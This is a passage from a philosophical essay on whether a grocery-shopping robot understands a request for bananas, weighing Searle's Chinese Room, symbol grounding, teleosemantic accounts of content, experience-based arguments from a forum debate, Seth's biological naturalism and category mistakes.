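∃*p* ∀*x* ((R(*x*, *p*) ∧ C(*x*)) → U(*x*))

To refute this, Searle needs something that runs the program, has the right connections and still doesn't understand. The man in the original room doesn't qualify, because he is cut off from the world. The man inside the robot runs the program, but the robot has the cameras and arms. His ignorance counts against the weaker claim only if a robot can't understand anything that the man operating it doesn't understand. Searle's story illustrates that assumption without supporting it. Jerry Fodor complained in 1980 that Searle had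 shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong sort of causal connection, and had inferred that no sort would work. Fodor also admitted that we don't know which connections are the right ones.

The same story would also count against brains. Light from a banana stops at the retina, and only nerve impulses travel on from there. If a signal couldn't have meaning because it arrived in coded form, nothing Joe sees in the shop could mean anything to him either. Ray Kurzweil makes a similar point about the chemicals that brains move around, which mean nothing in themselves. Searle assumes, as an empirical fact, that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and holds that running a program never is. He may be right, but he doesn't say which features of the brain produce intentionality, so we can't check a robot for them.

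The man would also be far too slow. If each camera image has 640 × 480 pixels with three colour values apiece, it contains 921,600 numbers. At one number a second, he would need more than ten days to read a single image. Daniel Dennett argues that a system too slow to keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Tim Maudlin disagrees, because speed isn't a necessary condition for thinking. Maudlin seems right about the logic, but a robot that takes ten days to read an image can't buy bananas in a working shop, so InPitzotl's argument from success doesn't apply to it. For the robot to shop successfully at ten images a second, the man would have to read over nine million numbers a second, and it is hard to be confident about what such a man would or wouldn't understand.

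### Memorising the rules

The best-known objection to the Chinese Room is the systems reply. Its supporters say the man is only one part of a larger system, as a processor is one part of a computer. They argue that the whole system, which also includes the rule book, the boxes of symbols and the man's notes, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. On this view, the man isn't the *x* in the formulas that runs the program, so his ignorance isn't a counterexample.

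Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do every calculation in his head. He could then leave the room and hold conversations in Chinese outdoors. The whole system would be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

Even without a robot, this rejoinder is open to doubt. Ned Block and David Cole both think that a man who had memorised the program would be more like two people in one head, one speaking only English and the other only Chinese. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations to catch a cricket ball, although we couldn't solve them ourselves. So the man may be wrong to infer that nothing in him is following the conversation just because he isn't.

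The rejoinder is weaker still when the system has a body, because the man can memorise rules and symbols but not a camera or an arm. If he learns the program by heart but stays inside the robot, part of the system remains outside him. If he climbs out and goes to the shop himself, using his own eyes and hands, he is the whole system, but now he sees bananas every time a certain pair of characters turns up on a slip. Crane thinks that if Searle began acting in the world of Chinese speakers he would "before too long come to realize what these symbols mean". Searle could object that the man learns this because he is a person who already knows about fruit, not because he is running a program. That is true, but it means we can no longer learn anything about programs with bodies from the case. If we hide what the man sees to stop him learning, we have put him back inside the robot.

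Suppose someone asks the robot in Chinese what it can see, and it answers that it is standing by the fruit. If we telephone the man inside and ask him the same question in English, he will say that he sees four walls and a lot of instructions. We also won't blame him if the robot knocks over a display of melons. So the man isn't the one doing the shopping, if anyone is.

That leaves the possibility that no one understands. *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, which is more pessimistic than Searle, takes the challenge of the Chinese Room to be explaining how a system can understand when the part of it that handles the symbols doesn't. It also argues that Searle grants too much, because the man at least understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it, while a computer's processor does none of this. The paper seems right to put the burden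 of proof on those who think the robot understands. Showing that Searle's inference fails doesn't show that it does, so they need a positive account of how the robot's states could be about bananas.

### Borrowed meaning

Searle bases his own diagnosis on a distinction between derived and intrinsic, or original, intentionality. The word "bananas" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about bananas only if someone interprets it that way. The writer's desire for bananas came before the list and was about bananas whether or not anyone interpreted it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. Searle thinks that only mental states have intrinsic intentionality, that they must be at least potentially conscious, and that a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the word on the list.

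The product codes in Toyota's robots fit this description well. People chose them and could reassign them so that the code for bananas stood for leeks. But the robot also has a network that returns a match when a certain product is in front of the camera, and this connection doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room". The robot's own location caused the sentence, so the sentence is about that robot, and a listener who takes it to be about a different robot is mistaken. If the sentence's meaning came only from interpretation, it is hard to see what the listener would be mistaken about. Searle could reply that the words in the sentence still get their meanings from English speakers. That is also true of most of Joe's sentences, though, so Searle needs a difference between the states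 that produce the robot's sentences and the states that produce Joe's.

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In keeping with his intentional stance, he thinks all intentionality is derived, including ours. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the distinction, arguing that intentionality is the same thing in silicon as in living tissue, and applies this to current language models. But it makes this claim only about what it calls "knowing" and leaves understanding for later treatment. On either view, the robot would be no worse off than Joe in this respect, but it wouldn't follow that it understands what he understands.

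Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) recently renewed the case on Searle's side. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a machine's sentences have literal meaning only if the machine has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. They reject the suggestion that a model could do without such intentions by deferring to human speakers. They allow that people can still learn true things from the outputs. If the robot came home and announced that the shop had run out of bananas, its owner could learn something about the shop from a sentence that, on their view, had no literal meaning. But their argument is about what a machine puts out, so it doesn't settle whether the robot understood the request for bananas, which came from a person who does have intentions.

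### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry into a problem that engineers might solve. He asked how the symbols in a computer could ever mean something to the computer, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would face the same problem, because each string of shapes would lead only to more strings of shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad's question is narrower than Searle's, since it concerns what symbols mean and not whether anything understands them. Harnad was also more hopeful than Searle, and proposed connecting the symbols to what a machine senses and does.

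*Vector Grounding?* (2023) argues that not every word has to be grounded directly. The word "apples" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. About a thousand words grounded in this way would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary through definitions. But those thousand words have to be learned some other way, because relying on definitions for them too would be circular.

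Language models raise the problem again because they learn from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts it and answers the castaways itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, and its replies about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people reading them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the problem through Searle's room, Harnad's dictionary and the octopus. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses his own thought experiment to argue that an "ambiguity barrier" stops language models from tying their words to definite concepts.

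Unlike the octopus, Toyota's grocery robot can often pick out a product on a shelf and grasp it. A machine that regularly puts bananas rather than oranges in its basket has settled one ambiguity that text might leave open, so it passes Harnad's test for the single word "bananas".

In *"Body Awareness"?* Harnad agrees that a robot body that can pick out and interact with things does ground words, but he calls this "completely trivial at toy-scale". He wants a machine that can do everything a person can do with words and things, for a lifetime, without anyone being able to tell the difference. It would also have to learn its categories from the bottom up, by dealing with their members. Adding a language model to a robot doesn't count. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a 2025 conversation with a chatbot, he dismisses such "hybrid" systems as something like a toddler with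 a dictionary. No grocery robot comes close to this standard. But it is an odd test of whether something has understood a request for bananas, since many people who understand such a request, including toddlers, would fail it in other respects.

### Causes, functions and mistakes

Harnad says what a machine must be able to do, but barely explains why doing it makes an inner state *about* anything. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain this without assuming any meaning from the start.

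One thing can carry information about another. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a state in the robot's computer carries information about bananas if bananas in front of the camera reliably cause it. But carrying information isn't enough for representation, since smoke doesn't represent fire to the chimney. Many theorists therefore add that the system must use the information. A robot that reaches out when the banana state comes on is using that information.

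Mistakes are still a problem for the theory that a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose a yellow courgette also sets off the robot's banana state. On this theory, the state is about bananas-or-yellow-courgettes, so the robot was right to reach for the courgette. In fact, it could never get anything wrong. But a state that can't be wrong doesn't seem to represent anything. The usual remedy is a teleological account, in which a state's history gives it a job. For example, some neurons at the back of the brain respond to edges, and they are there because responding to edges helped our ancestors. Responding to edges is therefore their job, and they do it badly when they fire without an edge.

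Dretske used such a history to exclude most machines. He held that when we use an adding machine, we do the adding, not the machine. He thought the states people build into a machine could seem perfect and still have the wrong origin, like the forged banknote that was a problem for InPitzotl's argument. But he accepted learning as well as evolution as a source of genuine content, so a machine that learned in the right way could have it.

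By that standard, Toyota's robot is a mixture. Engineers assigned the product codes and wrote the program that switches from driving to grasping, so people gave those parts their functions. The networks that recognise products got theirs through training, which may be close enough to learning. A sceptic will say that people chose the training examples and decided what counted as a correct answer. Teachers and parents do much the same for children, though children also have needs that no one had to specify.

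Millikan's condition is easier to meet, at least as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it. A form of words is about something when it performs its function by way of a mapping between the words and how things are. Toyota's stored map works rather like this. An entry records where the bananas are, and it gets the robot to them only if they are really there. If the staff moved them overnight, the entry is false. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has applied Millikan's theory to language models, but the 2026 paper objects that, even if he is right, this wouldn't show that a model has any mental properties. The objection applies to the robot too, because a map entry can be false without anyone supposing that the map believes it.

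### A robot that learned about walls

Cohen and Beal (1999), in *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, tried to build a machine whose symbols meant something to the machine itself. They complained that people give a program symbols that make sense to people, get back symbols that also make sense to them, and conclude that the program understood. Their example is ELIZA. A program like it could respond to "You never take out the trash" by offering to take out the trash, only because it has a rule for answering any sentence of the form "You never X". It wouldn't take out the trash even if someone connected it to a robot.

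The researchers gave their own robot, a Pioneer 1, a few small programs for moving, turning and opening its gripper, along with a drive to explore whatever it hadn't done lately or didn't recognise. As it moved around, it recorded about forty sensor values ten times a second. Statistical software searched this record for recurring sequences and grouped similar ones. Some of the groups corresponded to events such as bumping into a wall or grasping a cup, although nobody had told the robot about such events. The robot turned some of these patterns into planning steps and built a plan for a goal that came from its exploratory drive.

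Cohen and Beal were careful not to overstate what their robot understood. They say the meaning of "table leg" for the robot has to do with sudden deceleration and a complicated struggle to get free. It knew how its sensors reacted when it drove into a wall, but it had "no concept of wall" and didn't represent the collision as one thing running into another.

The grocery robot does worse by their standard, even though it is far more useful. People gave it its product categories, its goals and its definition of success. It checks its own results in a small way when it probes for a better grip, but programmers decided what counts as a grip. Training by trial and error wouldn't necessarily help. Cohen and Beal think it can produce meanings that belong to the machine, but they regret that researchers usually adjust the rewards until the machine does what the researchers want. A robot that fully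 met their standard might learn a great deal about groceries but never fetch any.

However, their objection to ordinary robots is mainly about the amount of engineering required. They accept that a determined enough engineer could duplicate what a machine would learn for any given task. They doubt only that there are enough engineers to do this for everything a person understands. If the task is one errand to one shop, their objection gives little reason to think the builders must have left something out.

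### Cameras, arms and vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière take up Harnad's problem for networks, which work on vectors, or long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding". The first four connect words to sensations and movements, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. They think the fifth, which they call referential grounding, is the one that matters, because it connects a representation to the thing it represents and the others only connect it to more representations.

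They support this claim, which goes against Harnad's solution, with a thought experiment. Suppose that millions of people wore an implant from birth that recorded everything they saw, heard and did, and that a network trained on the recordings learned to predict the next few seconds. In this network, the word "banana" would have rich links to the look of a banana and the movements of peeling one. Yet the network would have dealt only with recordings, so links to sensory data don't by themselves connect the word to actual bananas. Harnad replied that this misses the point, since his solution had always required the capacity to recognise and handle the things themselves. If so, the two sides are closer than they seem on what the network lacks, but they still disagree about whether a machine needs a body.

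The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must carry information about something in the world, and they must have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can meet both without sensing or acting in the world outside the computer. People's experience of the world shapes the text they write, so text indirectly carries information about things like bananas. And when developers train a model further to give accurate answers, the training preserves internal states partly because they carry such information.

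It follows that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a later blog post that a language model that turns requests into commands for a robot's control program does not gain any new ability to refer to things just because that program moves the robot. In a planner like the one Vakharia and colleagues built for restocking shelves, the word "bananas" would refer to whatever it referred to before the planner was attached to a machine. Coelho Mollo and Millière find vision-language-action models more interesting, because training connects what such a model sees to what it does and whether that succeeds. Training preserves some of the model's internal states because they help bring about the right result in the world. Among grocery robots, this design has the strongest case for having states that are about something, and on this theory it probably meets both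 conditions.

The robot's internal states may not be about bananas specifically. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a network represents could be alien to us, since it may track features that matter for its own task without dividing up the world as we do. A robot that has only had to tell bananas from oranges and apples may have a state that means something like "long yellow thing that comes away in the gripper". This would make no difference in most shops, but if a shop also sold plantains, the robot might bring one home by mistake. We would then have to decide whether it had mistaken a plantain for a banana or never had a state specifically about bananas.

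Not everyone accepts the theory. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here but holds that the problem remains unsolved. In a comment under the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes don't change this in principle. His objection overlooks part of the two conditions, which require a history of selection as well as a correlation. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, makes the harder objection that engineers also tune the simple controllers in ordinary machinery until they guide successful behaviour. If tuning by people is enough to give a network's states content, it is hard to say why it shouldn't do the same for a controller's.

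Searle's defenders can grant that something in the robot is about bananas and still deny that the robot understands the request. Many machines may have small amounts of this kind of content. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming that language models understand anything. On their view, neurons that respond to edges represent edges, and nobody thinks that a neuron understands what an edge is. Harnad partly agrees with Searle's defenders. In 2012 he argued that even a robot with fully grounded symbols could lack the feeling of understanding.

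## The case that understanding requires experience

Harnad's worry about a missing feeling is close to what Daemon had argued on the forum from the first post. Daemon held that however firmly engineers connected a robot's words to the things in a shop, the robot would understand none of them, because it feels and perceives nothing. InPitzotl called the requirement of feeling and perception "baggage". Daemon defended it mainly with examples, which are good but support claims of very different strengths.

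### Words learned by feeling

Someone in Daemon's house had just asked a two-year-old whether he wanted to play with his cars or do some gluing. Daemon thought the boy could understand the question only because he had wanted things himself, since an adult can teach the word "car" by pointing at one but can't point at wanting. The same goes for Daemon's earlier example of "good". Someone who had never felt pleasure or pain might learn which products people call good, but not what they mean by it.

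Hermeticus, another member of the forum, objected that cameras, thermometers and pressure sensors work on the same physical principles as our senses, so a computer could also experience "heavy" and "up". Daemon answered that a thermometer doesn't feel heat and a pressure sensor doesn't feel pressure. When the suction tool on Toyota's robot seals against a carton, a sensor reading changes and the program moves on to its next step. We can explain this without assuming that the robot feels anything.

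Gottfried Leibniz made a similar point three centuries ago by imagining a machine that supposedly thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, a visitor to an enlarged brain would do no better, seeing at most squirts of neurotransmitter. So not seeing any feeling among the robot's parts doesn't show that the robot feels nothing.

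Daemon also thought that a lack of experience would show in a machine's mistakes. In the sentence "The councillors refused to allow the protestors to demonstrate, because they advocated violence," most readers take "they" to mean the protestors. If we change "advocated" to "feared", they take it to mean the councillors. Daemon said that a computer can't work this out because it isn't immersed in our world. Daemon thought it would also miss what someone means by replying that the dog looks happy when asked where the roast beef is. InPitzotl answered that such failures only showed what programmers hadn't solved yet, and that in fifteen years Daemon might be surprised.

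It took about two. Chatbots now handle both kinds of example easily, and Daemon would hardly say that they acquired experience in the meantime. Daemon could say that chatbots get the right answers without understanding the sentences. That may be true, but then the wrong answers weren't good evidence of a lack of experience.

### Three claims about experience

Daemon's examples could support any of these claims:

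1. **Words for experiences.** To understand a word for an experience, such as "pain", one must have had that experience.
2. **Acquisition.** To come to understand anything at all, one must have had experiences of some kind.
3. **Constitution.** Experience is part of what understanding is, so only something conscious, or at least capable of consciousness, can understand anything.

The examples of "want" and "good" support the claim about words for experiences, as does the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, which TheMadFool brought into the thread. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. TheMadFool denied this, arguing that seeing red only translates a wavelength she already knew about into the language of the eye. That is hard to believe, since Mary could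 know the wavelength for years and still be surprised by how red looks.

Even so, people can understand much about experiences they have never had. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind participants knew fewer facts about the colours of particular things than sighted participants did. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way, for instance about why two fruits of the same kind would probably be the same colour. So it is more plausible to claim that someone who has never seen red cannot grasp part of what "red" means than to claim that they cannot understand the word at all.

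This argument also affects the grocery robot less than one might expect. "Please get me some bananas" contains no word for an experience. "I want some bananas" does, but the robot only has to recognise the sentence as a request, and it can do that without knowing what a craving is like. "Get some nice ones" is harder, because knowing what "nice" means may require experience. If experience were necessary only for words like "nice", the robot could still understand most of its shopping list.

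The claim about acquisition is closer to what Daemon wanted. Daemon said that everything we have learned comes from experience, though a person can understand something they haven't experienced if they have experienced something similar enough. TheMadFool replied with an argument from Socrates. We have the concept of perfect equality even though we never see two perfectly equal things, so not everything we know comes from experience. Daemon could answer that we get the concept by starting from nearly equal things and ignoring their differences.

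A more serious problem is that "experience" doesn't always mean conscious experience. A shop assistant with twenty years' experience has dealt with a lot of customers and learned from them. A robot has experience in that sense too if it has made thousands of trips to the shop and its makers have trained it on the results. Very plausibly, nobody can learn about the world without some contact with it, but that contact is experience in the shop assistant's sense. Daemon's argument requires the contact to be conscious, and the examples about gravity and bananas don't show that it must be.

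The forum examples don't support the claim about constitution, because they are about how people learn words. People could need experience to learn a word but not to keep understanding it, just as a house needs scaffolding only while it is being built.

### Pain, English and coloured swatches

Daemon remarked that one has to have felt pain to understand "pain". InPitzotl replied that there is a huge difference between needing X to understand X and needing X to understand anything. InPitzotl's first counterexample was congenital analgesia, a rare condition in which people are born unable to feel pain. People with this condition can obviously understand a request to go to the shop for bananas.

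Daemon agreed that understanding shopping doesn't require pain, but said it does require having experienced shopping. InPitzotl objected that pain is a feeling, which perhaps nobody can know from the outside, whereas shopping is an activity that anyone can watch. Daemon then weakened the requirement to having had similar experiences.

People with analgesia still see, hear, taste and want things, so they are not a counterexample to the claim that understanding requires *some* experience. The condition shows only that the pain example doesn't establish that general claim. Even if a person could manage without any one of sight, hearing, touch and so on, it wouldn't follow that they could manage without all of them at once.

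InPitzotl also gave the example of a person who has plenty of experience but knows no English. He added that many animals have experiences too, but only humans have mastered human language. Daemon replied that experience is necessary for understanding, but that this doesn't make it the explanation.

That reply is correct, though limited. Oxygen doesn't explain why only one of two matches in the same room lit, but neither would have lit without it. Likewise, experience can't explain the difference between two people, since both have it, even if it is essential. Only something that understood without having any experience would refute Daemon. Whether the robot understands is in dispute, so InPitzotl can't use it as a counterexample without assuming that it understands.

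But Daemon can't simply assume the opposite. We know matches need oxygen because they fail to light when we remove it. The nearest equivalent in people is blindsight, in which brain damage removes conscious sight from part or all of the visual field. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported on a man whose strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He wasn't aware of seeing anything, yet he walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting one. So a person can steer around things without consciously seeing them, as the grocery robot does.

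On the other hand, people with blindsight rarely use what they don't consciously see unless someone prompts them. This suggests that conscious sight helps people use information freely, for their own purposes. But the man in the corridor was awake and had understood the researchers' request, so his case can't show whether someone could understand a request without any experience at all.

Pitzotl's last example is a sorting test. Someone mixes red and green swatches and asks three people and a robot to separate them by colour. Jack has normal colour vision. Jane has an inverted spectrum, so what looks red to Jack looks green to her, and vice versa. The third person has protanopia, a form of red-green colour blindness. The robot has a colorimeter, an instrument that measures colour.

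InPitzotl describes each colour with three numbers. Every red swatch lies within 0.1 of (0.735, 0.265, 0) and every green one within 0.1 of (0.302, 0.692, 0.008). The distance between the two centres is

√((0.735 − 0.302)² + (0.265 − 0.692)² + (0 − 0.008)²) ≈ 0.61,

so the groups can't overlap, and Jack, Jane and the robot can tell them apart. The colour-blind man's eyes provide only two numbers, which InPitzotl gives as (1.000, 0.000) for the red centre and (0.992, 0.008) for the green. These are only about 0.011 apart. He would have great difficulty, unless he noticed that reds look darker to people with his condition.

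The robot, which experiences nothing, sorts as well as Jack and Jane, while the man who does experience the swatches sorts badly. InPitzotl concludes that even if people can sort colours only by experiencing them, this doesn't show that sorting colours requires experience. That is a good reply to Daemon's claim that all our information comes from experience, because little follows about machines from how people learn. Jane's result also supports InPitzotl, since if the sorting doesn't depend on which experience goes with which swatch, perhaps it doesn't depend on having an experience at all.

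But the test measures how well someone can tell colours apart, not how well they understand. The colour-blind man knows exactly what he has been asked to do, can explain why he is failing, and can borrow the colorimeter. Few people would say that a machine in a recycling plant understands recycling, even if it never makes a mistake when separating green bottles from brown ones. Daemon can therefore admit that the robot would win and still say that the man understands the task better.

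### Searle's connection principle

In 1990, Searle gave a general argument for his view that states with genuine intentionality must be at least potentially conscious, which he called the connection principle. The word "potentially" makes this much more plausible than a rule that we understand only what is in our thoughts at the moment. Joe still wants bananas while he is thinking about football on his way to the shop. We can put the argument in four steps:

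1. A mental state represents a thing in some ways and not in others. Searle calls this its aspectual shape. Joe can want bananas without wanting the cheapest fruit in the shop, even if bananas are the cheapest fruit.
2. Facts about Joe's behaviour and his neurons never completely settle which way he is representing the thing.
3. While he isn't thinking about bananas, his want consists of nothing but neurons in certain states.
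4. So the want can have an aspectual shape at that time only because those neurons are able to produce a conscious thought that has one.

If this is right, a robot that could never be conscious has no wants or beliefs about bananas, and presumably doesn't understand a request for them.

The weak point is step 2. On an ordinary day Joe would pick up the same bunch whether he wanted bananas or the cheapest fruit, but we could find out which he wanted by raising the price of bananas. Toyota's robot would pass the same test because it looks for the product code it was given, not for whatever is cheapest. So something in it seems to represent its target in one way and not another. Searle says only that such facts don't *completely* settle the matter, and cleverer examples could probably defeat any list of tests, but he still has to show that consciousness does settle it.

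Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, say that Searle's only argument is that potential consciousness is the one thing he can think of that would separate original intentionality from the fake kind. They report that most cognitive scientists weren't impressed. Many theories in psychology and linguistics explain what we do by rules that we could never become aware of, such as the rules we use to work out the grammar of a sentence. On Searle's principle, those rules aren't mental. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many people in cognitive science care whether they are. An engineer could be just as indifferent about the robot and say that whatever guides it to the bananas does so whether or not we call it mental.

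Searle's account also has an internal problem. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that it conflicts with the idea that unconscious mental states cause things. If the objective facts about Joe's brain have no aspectual shape, then while he is thinking about football, nothing in him represents bananas *as* bananas. Yet he walks past the apples and stops at the bananas. Either the unconscious state steers him because it is about bananas, in which case it has an aspectual shape without being conscious, contrary to Searle's account, or its being about bananas doesn't help explain what he does.

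According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Searle's original Chinese Room argument didn't directly support any conclusion about consciousness. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a sophisticated robot is as conscious as a dog without understanding any words.

### What it is like to understand

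Other philosophers make consciousness the source of intentionality, not just a condition for it. Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Brian Loar and Uriah Kriegel belong to the phenomenal intentionality programme. They hold that conscious states are about things because of their phenomenal character, meaning what it is like to have them. Many add that anything else, such as an unconscious belief or a shopping list, is about something only because of its connection with conscious states. On that view, the robot's internal states are about bananas only in the way the word "bananas" on a shopping list is.

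Galen Strawson's example of two men listening to the news in French helps show why someone might think understanding requires experience. Jacques speaks only French and Jack speaks only English. They hear the same sounds, but listening is a very different experience for Jacques, and Strawson thinks part of the difference is an experience of understanding. If so, Joe has an experience when he hears a request in English that he doesn't have when he hears it in Dutch, and that the robot never has.

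Most people will recognise the difference between hearing speech they understand and hearing speech they don't, but it may not involve a separate experience of understanding. Jacques, who understands the broadcast, hears where one word stops and the next begins, pictures what the newsreader describes and reacts to bad news. Those experiences might account for the whole difference. The feeling of understanding is also unreliable. People often have it when they have misunderstood, and a busy shop assistant can understand a request for bananas and hand them over while thinking about lunch, without any particular feeling. So the feeling looks more like something that usually accompanies understanding than like understanding itself.

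The programme's other main argument starts from a problem that also came up for the robot. The causes of a state and the training history behind it seem to leave several candidates for what the state is about, so the robot's banana state might be about long yellow things that come away in the gripper. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality say that our own thoughts don't have this problem. When Joe thinks about bananas, he knows that he isn't thinking about long yellow surfaces, and they argue that his experience makes this so.

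Experience may rule out some odd candidates for what a word refers to, but it doesn't settle every case. To someone who has never heard of plantains, a plantain on a stall can look exactly like a banana. If his word "banana" still doesn't apply to plantains, the reason must lie outside his experience, such as in how other people use the word or which fruit he learned it from. So even a person's words depend for their meaning on the kinds of causes and history that a robot can have. A defender of the programme can still say that experience is necessary, but the plantain example makes it harder to argue that experience is sufficient.

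### Caring about the bananas

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland said that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about understanding stories, in which people act out of shame, pride or love. Haugeland thought that readers can follow these characters because readers have lives of their own that can go well or badly. A program with nothing at stake could store any number of facts about shame and still not understand why a character lied.

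If the shop has run out of bananas, Joe may remember that they were for a birthday cake, feel bad for the child, and try the shop down the road, while Toyota's robot moves on to the next item. A programmer could tell the robot to try another shop, or to rank its errands by how upset people get when they fail, but Haugeland would say that it still wouldn't care whether it got the bananas.

People can understand a request without caring about it. A bored assistant can know what a customer wants and not care whether she gets it. Haugeland can reply that the assistant still cares about other things, such as keeping the job, just as people who feel no pain still have other experiences. He thought computers didn't care about anything at all.

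Whether this supports Daemon depends on what caring is. If it is a feeling, Haugeland's complaint is a version of the claim that experience is part of understanding. But in later work he explained genuine understanding by commitment, which means holding yourself to a standard and taking responsibility when your results don't meet it. A committed scientist who gets an impossible reading checks the equipment and, if necessary, gives up the theory. That commitment is at least partly a matter of what the scientist does, so a machine that did the same might satisfy Haugeland without feeling anything, although no grocery robot is close to questioning its own standards.

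### Seth's case from biology

InPitzotl and Daemon assumed that the robot has no experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for something close to this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious. He doesn't hold that all living things are conscious, and he leaves open whether life could be made of something other than carbon compounds.

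First, he questions the assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. In a popular argument for this assumption, someone's brain cells are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems absurd that their consciousness should vanish when one particular cell is replaced, or fade away while they go on talking normally. The argument concludes that silicon should be able to support consciousness too.

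Seth replies that such parts may be impossible to make. Neurons signal to one another partly with nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to keep harmful chemicals from building up inside them. It is hard to copy what a cell like that does without copying what it is made of. Seth accepts that this doesn't rule out a conscious computer, and says only that we shouldn't assume one is possible.

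His positive argument begins with perception. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and adjusts its guess about the world to reduce the error. It can also reduce the error by acting to make the signals match its predictions. Our conscious perception is the brain's current best guess.

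The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, more to control it than to learn about it. When we stand up, our blood pressure rises for a moment so that we don't faint. Seth thinks emotions are tied to this kind of regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad while the sight of a chair usually doesn't. The regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves from materials they take in. Seth concludes that we experience the world "with, through, and because of our living bodies".

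This gives Daemon's example of "good" a biological basis that it didn't have on the forum. If things feel good or bad to us because we have bodies to keep alive, then a robot lacks the feelings that the word came from, even if it predicts what its cameras will see and keeps track of its battery, which other people made and will replace.

Seth's critics mostly doubt that he has found anything that only living things have. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks a balanced science of AI consciousness needs biological naturalism, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might turn up in non-living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, goes further and doubts that anyone can draw a convincing limit around what could be conscious, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. This is a fair criticism of a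 strict rule that only living things can be conscious, but a weaker defence of the grocery robot, which is neither a hybrid nor much like a cell.

In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, Reichert notes that language models can already serve as the "brain" of a physical robot, so we will soon have machines that *seem* conscious, if we don't have them now. Seth expects people to mistake them for conscious beings, because when something talks, we tend to assume that intelligence and consciousness go together.

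That warning also makes it harder to use Seth's work to argue that the robot doesn't understand. He defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system, and he thinks either could in principle exist without the other. He remarks that computers play a version of chess even if they have no humanlike understanding of it, but he doesn't argue that understanding requires consciousness. So if Seth is right, Daemon has a much better reason to say that the robot feels nothing while it shops, but still has to show that it must feel something to understand its errand.

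## Whether it is a category mistake to say that a robot understands

If Daemon is right that it is a category error to say a robot understands, that would settle the matter without any argument about feelings. A robot would not be the kind of thing that can shop or understand, so nobody would need to test it or look inside it, just as nobody needs to test whether the number two is asleep.

Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In *The Concept of Mind* he describes a foreigner who visits Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is just the way the places he has already seen are organized. Ryle thought philosophers make the same mistake when they treat the mind as one more thing, hidden behind what a person does.

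This version of the idea supports the case for the robot's understanding more than it supports Daemon's position. Someone who watches the robot find the bananas, pay for them and carry them home, and then asks where the shopping was, sounds much like Ryle's visitor. Ryle wouldn't have concluded that the robot understands, since he denied intelligence to clocks and circus seals. But he objected to looking for an extra ingredient, and Daemon wants one. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, doubted that Ryle's example had persuaded anyone that a person's mind is related to their body as a university is to its buildings.

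Daemon needs the plainer kind of category mistake, where a word goes with the wrong kind of subject, as in Ryle's "Saturday is in bed". Ofra Magidor (2025) writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Category Mistakes* that it isn't entirely clear how Ryle's claims about the mind relate to sentences like that one.

### Why such sentences sound wrong

Nobody has a good definition of a category mistake. Dictionaries define it as giving a thing a quality that belongs only to things of another category, which is too broad. "Two is odd" gives the number two a quality that only odd numbers have, but the sentence is just false, not a category mistake. Magidor therefore starts from clear examples, such as "The number two is blue", and asks what is wrong with them. Linguists and philosophers have given several answers, and each has different consequences for the claim that a robot understands.

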